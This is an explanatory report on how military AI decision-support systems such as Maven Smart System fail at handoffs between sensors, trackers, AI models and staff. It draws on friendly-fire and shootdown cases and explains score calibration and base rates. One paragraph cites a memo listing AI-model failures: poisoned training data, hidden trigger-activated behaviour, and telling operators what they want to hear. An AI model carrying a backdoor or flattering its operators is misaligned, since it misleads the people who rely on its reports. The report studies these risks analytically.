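# How Military Decision-Support Systems Fail at the Interfaces Between Their Parts

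## What a layered decision-support system is and what its parts pass to each other

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that processes data and offers people detections, rankings or courses of action, while a person formally decides. Armed forces use these systems to identify what is on a battlefield, choose what to attack, and pick the aircraft or gun to use. The person can always refuse. But in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on the US military's use of this software, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has already framed the choice before the person makes it. They also point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover the software.

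A commander's screen shows the output of a chain of separate parts, which different teams build, often years apart. An interface is the boundary where one part's output becomes another part's input. It can be a link between two programs, or the screen or voice channel between software and people. A handoff occurs when a single claim, such as "there is a vehicle at this grid reference" or "this building is a barracks", crosses an interface and the receiver then acts on it.

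### The layers

Eight layers, somewhat simplified, are enough to follow a claim from the world to an order.

| Layer | Receives | Emits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Light, radar echoes, radio signals | Timed measurements: an image, a position, a recording |
| Track | Successive measurements | A running record of one moving object, with its position, speed and sometimes an identity |
| Fusion | Tracks and reports from several sources | One estimate of what is where |
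| Intelligence database | Estimates, analysts' reports, documents | Stored records of places, units and equipment, which others look up later |
| AI model | Images, text, database records | Labels, patterns or summaries, often with a score |
| Recommendation tool | Possible targets, own forces, weapons, constraints | A ranked list of targets or of ways to strike one |
| Human staff | The ranking and some of the material behind it | A checked target, legal advice, a briefing |
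| Commander | The briefing and the options | An order, a refusal or a request for more |

A radar produces a series of echoes, and software groups those that seem to come from one object into a record called a track. For aircraft, the identity attached to a track often comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query and coded reply that marks an aircraft as friendly. Fusion combines reports from several sources into one estimate. For example, images from two cameras and an intercepted radio call may be combined into a single symbol on a map. The staff's jobs include target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a proposed target.

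A claim changes in kind as it moves up through the system's layers. An echo is identified as an object, then as a truck, then as a rocket launcher. The launcher is then designated a target and added to a list of strike options. Each step adds an interpretation, and the wording usually gets shorter as the interpretation gets stronger.

Eight layers have seven handoffs between them. If each handoff independently preserves a given caveat 95 percent of the time, the caveat reaches the commander about 70 percent of the time (0.95^7). Real losses are less random, because a caveat disappears every time the receiving format has no field for it.

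### Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System (MSS) gives users access to most of these layers through one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system's design in detail and draws partly on unpublished documentation from Palantir, the data-integration company that builds the platform. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. "Maven" strictly means that whole programme, including the models that recognise objects in images. MSS is the platform that takes in those models' output along with much other data.

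Project Maven began in response to the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, where cameras recorded more video than trained analysts could watch and some drones filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. As a commercial comparison, CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, has said the old targeting process used eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next.

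Other services want the same thing. The US Coast Guard "must drastically compress decision cycles and increase their accuracy", according to a planning document that Harper (2026) quotes in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. The public evidence, however, mostly concerns speed. CSIS concludes that MSS can speed up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgment, but its figures cover speed, numbers of targets and staffing, and include no error rates. The complaint about eight or nine systems also leaves out a drawback of automating the transfers between them. Automation removes the delay of moving detections by hand, but it also removes the people who could read those detections and query an old date or an odd location.

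Claims first enter Maven through data feeds. In 2024, the deployment at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to a book by Katrina Manson cited by CSIS. CSIS adds, citing unnamed industry sources, that the number has since grown significantly. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps among the inputs, and reports officials' figure of about 6 million pages of text a day. The Marine Corps has also replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, so units' own accounts of events now enter through the platform.

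A single hub is attractive partly because it needs fewer connections. Linking 179 sources directly to one another would take 15,931 connections (179 × 178 ÷ 2), while linking each to a common platform takes 179. But each connector has to translate its source's data. CSIS notes that many sensor platforms came with custom data formats that are not easily compatible. Whoever writes a connector has to choose which of the source's fields have a counterpart on the shared map, and what happens to the rest.

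Next, computer-vision models, which are AI models trained to recognise things in pictures, search live satellite and drone video and label possible targets. Each of these detections appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The AI model here comes directly after the sensor, much earlier than the table places it; in working systems the layers overlap and loop back. Human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, a step that CSIS describes as quick and straightforward in MSS. The value of a validation depends on what the analyst could see then and on what the next person takes "validated" to mean.

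A user who selects a detected target can open the recommendation tool. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets for the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The same interface carries the strike order and the video of the result.

A Palantir layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform adds large language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to unpublished documentation reviewed by CSIS, one of its tools answers questions about documents that users upload, another provides interactive assistants, and a third lets people without programming skills build functions that run on a language model. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that language models can also process thousands of image detections and pick out patterns over time. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, an outside company's AI system detected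 objects, MSS took in the detections, and a language-model agent answered questions about them. The person asking is then three steps from the image, because one supplier's model has labelled it, MSS has stored the label, and another supplier's model has put the label into a sentence.

The government owns the platform. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that all oversight of MSS move to the CDAO. The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, after a presidential directive to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the office's programmes continue unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO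 as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley still leads the office. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm the name of Maven's programme director, and an unnamed source said that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer holds the post, Vincent reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

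The language models have changed as well. Anthropic's Claude powered the language functions until 2026, when the company and the Pentagon clashed over contract limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had left Anthropic "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports Michael's view that Maven users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael speaks for one side of a lawsuit, and he did not specify which model now serves which Maven tool. Replacing a model matters even if every new model is an improvement, because staff get used to how the old one expresses uncertainty and what it tends to leave out. The new model may score as well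 on every test but express the same uncertainty differently, while the screen looks the same as before.

### Component failures and interface failures

A component failure happens when a part doesn't meet its specification. For example, a camera sends a frozen frame, or smoke reduces the share of vehicles an image model labels correctly from the specified 90% to 60%. An interface failure happens when every part meets its specification but the system still produces an error because one part misinterprets another's output. For example, one program may stamp a vehicle's position with the time of transmission, while the next reads the stamp as the time of observation. Both programs work as designed, but if the message waits in a queue for five minutes before it is sent and the vehicle is moving at 60 kilometres an hour, the map is wrong by 5 kilometres.

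The distinction between interface and component failures is useful because acceptance tests compare each part with its existing specification. Both programs in this example would pass, and testing each one more thoroughly would not expose the error. Any such case can also be called a component failure, since a better specification would have required the right time stamp, and such errors are often repaired by correcting it.

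Most of the technical failures that Rosen and Anderson-Samways list occur in the AI model itself: corrupted training data, hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and a tendency to tell operators what they want to hear. They say researchers have observed these failures in experiments and that they could plausibly affect military systems, but not that they already have. Their memo also discusses automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, which is closer to an interface failure. They argue that operators check less, particularly when a system combines several analytical steps into a single recommendation. The Georgetown research centre CSET goes further and advises commanders to judge people and software as a single system.

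An invented case shows how a system can fail even when its parts are sound. At 06:10 a drone films a crane truck beside a warehouse. An image model labels it a rocket launcher with a score of 0.82, and gives "crane truck" 0.11. The software forwards only the top label, and only if its score is above 0.80. A fusion program searches for other reports nearby, finds a nine-day-old intercepted radio call that placed a rocket unit in the village, and joins the two. The map now shows one symbol, labelled "launcher, two sources, high confidence". An analyst opens the image, sees a long truck inside the box and presses "validate", which in this unit's procedure means that the label is plausible. The recommendation tool ranks an aircraft that can strike in four minutes above one that needs fifteen. The commander sees a validated launcher and two aircraft, and picks the nearer one.

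Each part of that chain worked as intended. The model was right as often as it had been in testing, the fusion program joined reports within its permitted distance, and the analyst followed the procedure. Three things went wrong between the parts.

The date of the radio call and the second label were both lost on the way up. This is context loss, in which a handoff drops facts needed to judge a claim, such as its date, source, caveats or alternatives.

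The word "high" on the map misstated confidence, meaning that it conveyed more certainty to the receiver than the evidence supported. The 0.82 was a model's internal score. It would have meant that 82 in 100 such labels are correct only if the model were well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often its claims were true. The second source added less than it seemed to, because a nine-day-old call is weak evidence of where a truck is this morning.

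Authority shift is a change in who or what in effect decides, without a change in who is formally responsible. The commander was responsible throughout, but an engineer's threshold of 0.80 and an analyst's click had in effect settled whether the truck was a launcher, though neither of them had meant to approve a strike. The commander could only choose between two aircraft. Automation bias would make this worse, but the error does not depend on it, because the screen showed even a perfectly sceptical commander no reason to doubt the identification.

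### What a complete handoff carries

Working back from the crane truck, a handoff is complete if it gives the receiver five things.

1. The claim, in words that mean the same to sender and receiver. "Long truck, probably a launcher" survives a handoff better than "target".
2. Its source and its date, where the date is that of the observation and not of the message. The fuller version of this is provenance: the record of where a piece of information came from, when, and what was done to it.
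3. What its confidence means. A receiver needs to know whether 0.82 is a tested frequency or only a score for ranking, and on what kind of images anyone tested it.
4. The rejected alternatives. "Crane truck, 0.11" takes up little room and would have given the analyst a specific thing to look for.
5. Who must decide, and what exactly. This includes what earlier people have already checked, so that nobody relies on a check that nobody made.

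Reading everything on this list takes time, and forces buy these systems to save time. Harper reports that the Coast Guard's public description of a related project, Coastal Sentinel, promises software that "cuts out the clutter". A nine-day-old date can look like clutter until a decision depends on it. But a commander with minutes to act cannot read the full history of every symbol on a map, and will miss the one relevant caveat if it is buried under forty others. The list therefore sets out what must accompany a claim and remain available to the receiver. How much of it to show on the first screen is a separate design question.

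Even a favourable picture of an AI-DSS can fall short of this standard. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's illustrative case, analysts receive a ranked target list with confidence levels, sourcing and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. When the target later prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only assets already in the area, and the software warns that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The right people receive this warning in time to weigh it. However, Rosen and Anderson-Samways do not explain what the confidence levels mean or mention what else each target might be.

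## From sensor to track: how the system loses hold of which object is which

Early in the processing chain, software groups separate sensor readings into tracks, each meant to represent one object. This grouping determines which object the system is describing when it tells a commander about a target. If the grouping is wrong, a true statement about one aircraft gets attached to another. Later layers are unlikely to detect the error because they usually receive the track without the readings behind it.

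### How readings become a labelled track

A radar sends out a pulse, times the echo and records which way its antenna was pointing. This gives the object's distance and direction at a particular moment, each with some error. If the direction is off by 0.2 degrees, an aircraft 50 kilometres away appears about 175 metres to one side of its real position.

Software then has to convert the measurement to a shared clock and map, using the radar's position, heading and clock time. Ordinary measurement noise scatters readings around the true position, so it tends to average out. A wrong clock or heading shifts all the readings in a consistent way, and averaging doesn't remove this shift, which engineers call a bias.

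Next comes association, in which the software works out whether the reading belongs to an object it is already following. It projects each existing track forward to the time of the reading and measures how far the reading falls from the predicted position. A miss of 300 metres means little if the expected error is 200 metres, and a great deal if it is 20. The usual test therefore scales the distance by the expected error:

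d² = (Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²

Here Δx and Δy are the east–west and north–south differences between the reading and the prediction, and σx and σy are the expected errors in those differences. (If the two errors are correlated, d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the vector of differences and S is its covariance matrix.) The reading can join the track if d² is below a threshold called the gate. If the errors follow a bell curve, a gate of 9.21 admits 99 percent of a track's own readings.

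The expected error grows while a track goes without readings, so the gate widens. Designers have to compromise on its size. If the gate is too tight, the software loses the aircraft when it turns, and then starts a new track for it with a new number and no identity. If the gate is too loose, the software adds a nearby aircraft's readings to the track.

The last step is to attach an identity label to the track. The label can come from an IFF reply, a flight plan, the aircraft's own report over a data network, or an operator's judgment. It normally stays with the track for as long as the track continues, even if the readings start coming from a different aircraft.

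### Two aircraft swap labels

Suppose two jets, A and B, are flying east side by side, A 400 metres north of a reference line and B 400 metres south. A has answered an IFF query, so its track is labelled "friend", while B's is labelled "unknown". The radar then gets no usable readings for 30 seconds, and during the gap the jets cross over. When readings resume, A is 300 metres south of the line and B is 300 metres north. The software had predicted that both would fly straight on, and its expected error has grown to 250 metres. The east–west positions match the prediction, so only the north–south differences matter.

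| Pairing | Miss for each track | d² for each track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: each track takes its own jet's reading | 700 m | (700/250)² = 7.84 | 15.68 |
| Swapped: each track takes the other jet's reading | 100 m | (100/250)² = 0.16 | 0.32 |

Both pairings pass the gate, and the software picks the one with the lower total. B is now labeled "friend" and A is labeled "unknown". If the jets then keep flying straight, every later reading fits the wrong track well and the swap becomes permanent. The tracker has met its specification throughout, because the swapped pairing was the more likely one for aircraft that mostly fly straight.

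A new IFF query would expose the swap if the IFF works and someone sends the query. Some trackers also use multiple hypothesis tracking, which keeps several possible pairings of readings and tracks until later readings make one more likely. But this does little to show the commander the uncertainty if the map can display only one symbol with one label.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed the second. The cruiser's team also targeted a third jet but did not fire. The Navy released its 152-page investigation a year later, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*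 (2025) describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on the carrier group's deployment. Some of the public explanation comes from unnamed officers at a press briefing.

The cruiser's Aegis weapon system is older than today's AI models, but an AI-DSS would start from the same kind of tracks. A ship like the Gettysburg has several ways to identify an approaching jet as friendly, but most of them were working poorly that night.

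Link 16 is the radio data network over which ships and aircraft exchange tracks and report their own positions. Air Force Times reports that its performance had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and that it went down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m., apparently in Zulu (universal) time. The shots came at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., more than two hours after the network returned, so that outage cannot be the whole explanation. But The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes a passage in which the investigators also listed a Link 16 "PPLI issue" among the ship's deficiencies. In PPLI messages, each participant reports its own position and identity. If those messages fail, a ship can be on the network and its crew still unable to see which tracks are their own side's jets.

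IFF performed worse. The War Zone reports that watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, told investigators of several intermittent faults. Sometimes the display showed out-of-date IFF returns, or none from Mode 5, the encrypted military form of IFF. At other times IFF tracks spiralled, or IFF data did not correlate with CEC, a network that pools radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. These faults appear to cover most of the steps described above. An out-of-date return is a timing fault, a missing Mode 5 return is a lost identity reading, and a failure to correlate with CEC is a failure of association. Business Insider adds that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment.

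The strike group had left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed. The watch in the combat information center, the room where the crew reads the tracks and directs weapons, changed over while the jets were on their way back. The incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction, according to The Washington Times (2025). This context was lost between shifts, and it changed what the screen meant. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a contact is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and a working IFF set gets a reply from 98 percent of friendly jets. Silence then leaves a 2 percent chance that the contact is friendly (0.02/1.02). If the set fails half the time, the chance is 34 percent (0.51/1.51), but the screen still shows "unknown".

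Other sources of information were also limited. A helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced the coverage of its main radar until shortly before the shots, and the E-2D radar plane overhead had radar trouble too. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but had taken no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. Its watch team did not understand "the departure and return to force plan", according to investigators quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Houthis had responded to the strikes sooner than expected, and commanders had switched some of the strike jets to defending the group, a change that surprised the cruiser's captain. Observers on the cruiser then came to believe that all the friendly aircraft had landed, which would have meant that an unknown contact flying towards the ships was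 almost certainly a threat. The team mistook the two jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

The warnings came too late for the first jet. Air Force Times puts the first sign of trouble on the strike group's staff at 11:25, when the group's lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, on what others had identified as a missile. Then came a voice call: "Stop shooting at us." On these times both warnings arrived after the shooting had begun, and the delay that investigators criticised came afterwards. For almost five minutes the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. The War Zone reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. (It also places the first shot shortly before 2 a.m. local time, whereas 11:25 p.m. Zulu would be 2:25 a.m. in the Red Sea.)

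Accounts of the second missile differ too. According to the Associated Press, the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The jet's crew told investigators they saw its motor burn out and that it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. A deliberate abort would mean that somebody on the cruiser had recognised the mistake within about a minute, but the missile could have burned out and missed, as the crew described, without anyone having done so.

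Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's own summary, lists too little integrated training, a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up) and poor cohesion across the group as contributing causes. There is good evidence for all three. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and an oiler shortage had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators also thought the admiral in charge should have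 stopped the second shot.

The Navy's summary does not mention equipment. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to accept because the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. Officers at the briefing said that the IFF interoperability problem affected ships "across the board" and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. That criticism is fair to anyone who knew of the faults, but the earlier failure was that nobody had told the operators who had just come on watch.

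### Two later shootdowns without a published cause

The Gettysburg inquiry is unusual because it was made public. On the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E jets during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. The next day, CENTCOM, the US command for the region, issued a statement. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and describes the cause as under investigation. The Wall Street Journal then reported, from three unnamed people familiar with initial reports, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had fired the missiles. The War Zone found this consistent with the damage to one of the jets but could not confirm it. Air Data News later noted that neither government had confirmed which platform or weapon was involved.

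No official cause of the Kuwaiti incident appears to be public as of early December 2026. On 4 December another US aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press report on the shootdown, mentions the Kuwaiti incident but gives no reason for it. The F-16 investigation is also still open. The Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting", which could mean a swapped label, a broken IFF set or a pilot's misjudgment. Neither case is yet evidence of a particular failure between sensor and track.

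### A reply from the wrong aircraft: USS Vincennes, 1988

Official reports on three older disasters describe the fault in more detail. On 3 July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the Airbus, which was climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight, for an attacking F-14 fighter.

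Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry, whose report appeared in redacted form that August. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian IFF code, but an operator reported a military code that the crew linked to F-14s. According to the investigators, the operator selected the aircraft on the IFF console soon after take-off, which placed a small listening window over it, but the window did not follow the aircraft. For about a minute and a half it stayed near Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, and it probably picked up a reply from one of them. The console worked as designed, but the operator attached a genuine reply to the wrong aircraft.

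Several people in the control room also mistakenly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Fogarty's team attributed this to "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data". The displays made the mistake easier to make, because the large screens did not show altitude and operators had to compare successive numbers on a small one to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

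Later reconstructions offer another explanation for the reported descent. The Vincennes had first given the airliner track number 4474, while a nearby frigate, the Sides, had called it 4131. When the data link matched the two tracks, it kept 4131 and released 4474, which then went to a distant US Navy attack aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who looked up 4474 after that would have seen the attack aircraft's data instead of the airliner's. This interface failure fits the reports of a descent well. But it doesn't show that anyone actually read the wrong record, the inquiry did not base its explanation on it, and the IFF error has firmer support.

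### Errors of time and direction: Dhahran and Flight PS752

A tracker can also lose an object because its clock or compass is wrong. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A US Army Patriot air-defence battery was covering the area but did not fire. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, explained why in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

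After detecting a missile, the Patriot's software predicted where the missile should appear next and searched only the range gate, a window around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time, which the system's clock counted in whole tenths of a second. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. Binary cannot represent 0.1 exactly, and the value stored in the computer's 24-bit registers was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error had grown to 0.34 seconds.

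| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the search window |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.07 s | 137 m |
| 100 | 0.34 s | 687 m |

By their estimate the system would lose a Scud after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The slow clock alone need not have disrupted tracking, which depends on the interval between two readings. If both times carry almost the same error, subtraction removes nearly all of it. But the mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to the software but not everywhere it was needed. One time in the calculation could then come from the old conversion and the other from the new one, leaving the full 0.34-second error in the interval. The partial update therefore made tracking less accurate than if both times had used the old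 conversion.

The Army also failed to give the battery a complete warning. Israeli users had reported the drift two weeks before the attack. On 21 February the programme office warned units that "very long run times" could shift the window, but it did not specify how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

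An error in direction can be just as serious. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's accident investigators stated in their final report of March 2021 that the unit had moved during the night and its crew had not realigned the system to north. Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. This error rotated the airliner's position on the map and its course by the same angle, so although it was flying northwest from an airport outside the capital, it appeared to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The radar's measurements of distance, speed and height could all have been correct. The operator reported a target to the coordination centre, but the message did not get through, and the operator fired without the required approval.

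Iran was investigating its own armed forces. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, set up a forensic team that found no evidence of premeditation but criticised Iran for offering little to support its account. The misalignment is a plausible mechanism and fits the geometry, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the clock error at Dhahran, where auditors could redo the arithmetic.

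### Which errors more sensors cure

Adding sensors works well against noise and gaps. Averaging the positions from four independent radars, each with a random error of 100 metres, reduces the error to about 50 metres. In the worked example, a second radar watching through the 30-second gap would probably have prevented the label swap. When a helicopter landing restricts a ship's own view, a working radar elsewhere can cover for it. A separate source of identity also helps, as long as it doesn't depend on the same faulty link.

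If four radars share a bias because they take their time from one wrong clock, their average is as wrong as each of them, but their agreement makes the position look better supported. If only one radar has a bias, the result depends on whether the bias puts its readings outside the gate. Suppose two radars watch the same aircraft from 100 kilometres away, with a combined expected error of 200 metres, and one of them faces 1 degree off true. Its reading falls about 1,750 metres from the other's, d² is about 76, and the software creates a second aircraft that does not exist. At 0.3 degrees, the readings are about 520 metres apart, d² is about 7, and the software merges them into a single track in the wrong place. The larger error is easier to catch because a duplicate aircraft on the map gives somebody a reason to investigate.

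Each new sensor also adds a clock, a heading and often a set of track numbers to reconcile with the others. One airliner had two track numbers, 4474 and 4131, because two ships were watching it. When ships share tracks, a wrong label can spread to people who never saw the original readings, and they may take its appearance on several screens as confirmation.

A correct identification helps only if it reaches the person about to act. Civilian controllers in Tehran knew PS752's identity and position. The Truman group's staff could see friendly tracks where the cruiser's team saw missiles. A message from the previous watch that the IFF was failing would have helped that team more than another radar.

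## How a confidence figure changes meaning on its way up

Even when the software has attached every reading to the right object, somebody still has to judge what the object is and how sure they are. That judgment often begins as a number from an AI model, which is then replaced by a word or a colour, or dropped, before it reaches the commander. Even when the number is passed on unchanged, people can take it to mean different things. "90%" can mean that a detector finds 90 percent of launchers, that 90 percent of its alerts are right, or that it gave one image a score of 0.90.

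### What a score is

An image model's last step produces one raw number for each label it knows. Many models then turn the raw numbers into scores with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the raw number for label i, and the sum runs over all the labels. The scores are positive and add up to 1, which makes them look like probabilities. In the crane-truck example, raw numbers of 4.0 for "launcher", 2.0 for "crane truck" and 1.54 for a third label, "bus", would give scores of 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07.

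The formula does not make the model well calibrated. Doubling all three raw numbers would leave the labels in the same order but raise the top score to 0.98. Training tends to raise top scores in the same way, because it keeps rewarding the model for scoring the correct label higher on images it has already seen, long after it gets nearly all of them right.

Because the list of labels is fixed, a model also has to score objects that fit none of them. If its only labels are launcher, crane truck and bus, it has to divide its score among those three even when the object is a drilling rig. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jatho and Kroll, 2022), an essay on the fragility of military AI, points out that such systems give guidance even when no pattern they have learned applies.

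A score can also become attached to a different claim. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article, imagines coalition troops driving a Soviet-era T-72 tank that a model labels "hostile" with 89 percent confidence. The image may be excellent evidence that the vehicle is a T-72 but much weaker evidence of who is inside. If one program scores the type of vehicle and the next converts "T-72" to "hostile", the second program should not attach the 89 percent to the new label.

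### Measuring calibration

To check what a score is worth, testers run the model on images whose contents they know, sort its labels into bands by score, and compare the average score in each band with the share of labels that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − average score_b|

where n_b is the number of labels in band b and N is the total. An invented test with 1,000 labels shows the arithmetic.

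| Score band | Labels | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.90 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90–1.00 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

Weighting each gap by the number of labels gives 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.06, an ECE of 0.10. The scores in this test are too high in every band, by an average of 10 percentage points.

Gaps of this size are realistic. Guo, Pleiss, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured an ECE of about 16.5 percent for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. They reduced it to little more than 1 percent with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw numbers by one constant before the softmax step. In the crane-truck example, a constant of 2 would turn 0.82 into 0.60. The method corrects the scores without changing the order of the labels.

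Language models can lose calibration during later training. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 on a set of exam questions before the training that turned the model into an assistant, and 0.074 afterwards. Both figures measure the calibration of the probabilities the model assigned to answers A to D. When a chatbot writes "I am about 80 percent sure", the 80 is part of the text it generates, so the calibration of such statements needs to be tested separately.

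A model can have a perfect ECE and still be useless for choosing between objects. This happens if it gives every object a score of 0.50 in a test where half the labels are right. Errors can also cancel within a band of scores. If labels scored around 0.80 are right 90 percent of the time in desert images and 70 percent of the time in snow, an even mixture of the two shows no gap between score and accuracy, so a unit fighting in snow needs the figure for snow.

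For this reason, calibration error is hard to show on a screen. Small Wars Journal proposes showing operators "92% confident with ±15% calibration error". That would warn them that the score may be off, but it presents an average gap between confidence and accuracy as a margin around each score, and the top of the range would be 107 percent. A display could instead show that, in tests on images like this one, labels with this score were right 77 percent of the time.

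### When conditions differ from the test

Calibration depends on the test images as much as on the model. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig, Ren and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on pictures that were blurred, fogged or otherwise damaged at increasing levels of severity. Accuracy fell, and calibration got worse because the confidence scores did not fall enough to match. Temperature scaling worked well on clean pictures but poorly on damaged ones, because the experimenters had chosen its constant using clean pictures. Combining several separately trained models reduced the decline in calibration but did not prevent it.

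More recent field evidence covers only accuracy. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. If the confidence scores had matched the success rate in Afghanistan and stayed the same in the Philippines, they would have been 40 points too high there. An operator might see the same boxes with the same numbers and have no sign that accuracy had dropped.

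Retraining helps a model adapt to new conditions, but it can also change what the model's confidence scores mean. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how the early algorithms in Ukraine were not adapted to snow or tanks, and how staff gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight. A threshold of 0.80 that suited the old model may let through far more errors with the new one, even if the new model is better, so somebody has to repeat the calibration test after each retraining and tell the people downstream the result.

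Jatho and Kroll write that models trained on a particular image distortion can match or exceed people on that distortion, but that the improvement does not carry over to others. They also object to a general's claim that software could surely beat a 90 percent pass mark on flash cards for recognising vehicles. The cards are a narrow test, and people in combat also cope with dirt on the lens, missing parts of the picture and an enemy trying to deceive them.

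### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a detector that performs exactly as tested can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose it flags 90 percent of launchers and 5 percent of other objects, and one object in 100 is a launcher. Among 10,000 objects, it flags 90 of the 100 launchers and 495 of the 9,900 other objects. Only 90 of its 585 alerts, or about 15 percent, are right.

In general, if s is the share of launchers it finds, f the share of other objects it wrongly flags and b the share of objects that are launchers (the base rate), then:

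share of alerts that are right = sb / [sb + f(1 − b)]

| Launchers among all objects | Right alerts per 10,000 objects | False alerts per 10,000 objects | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

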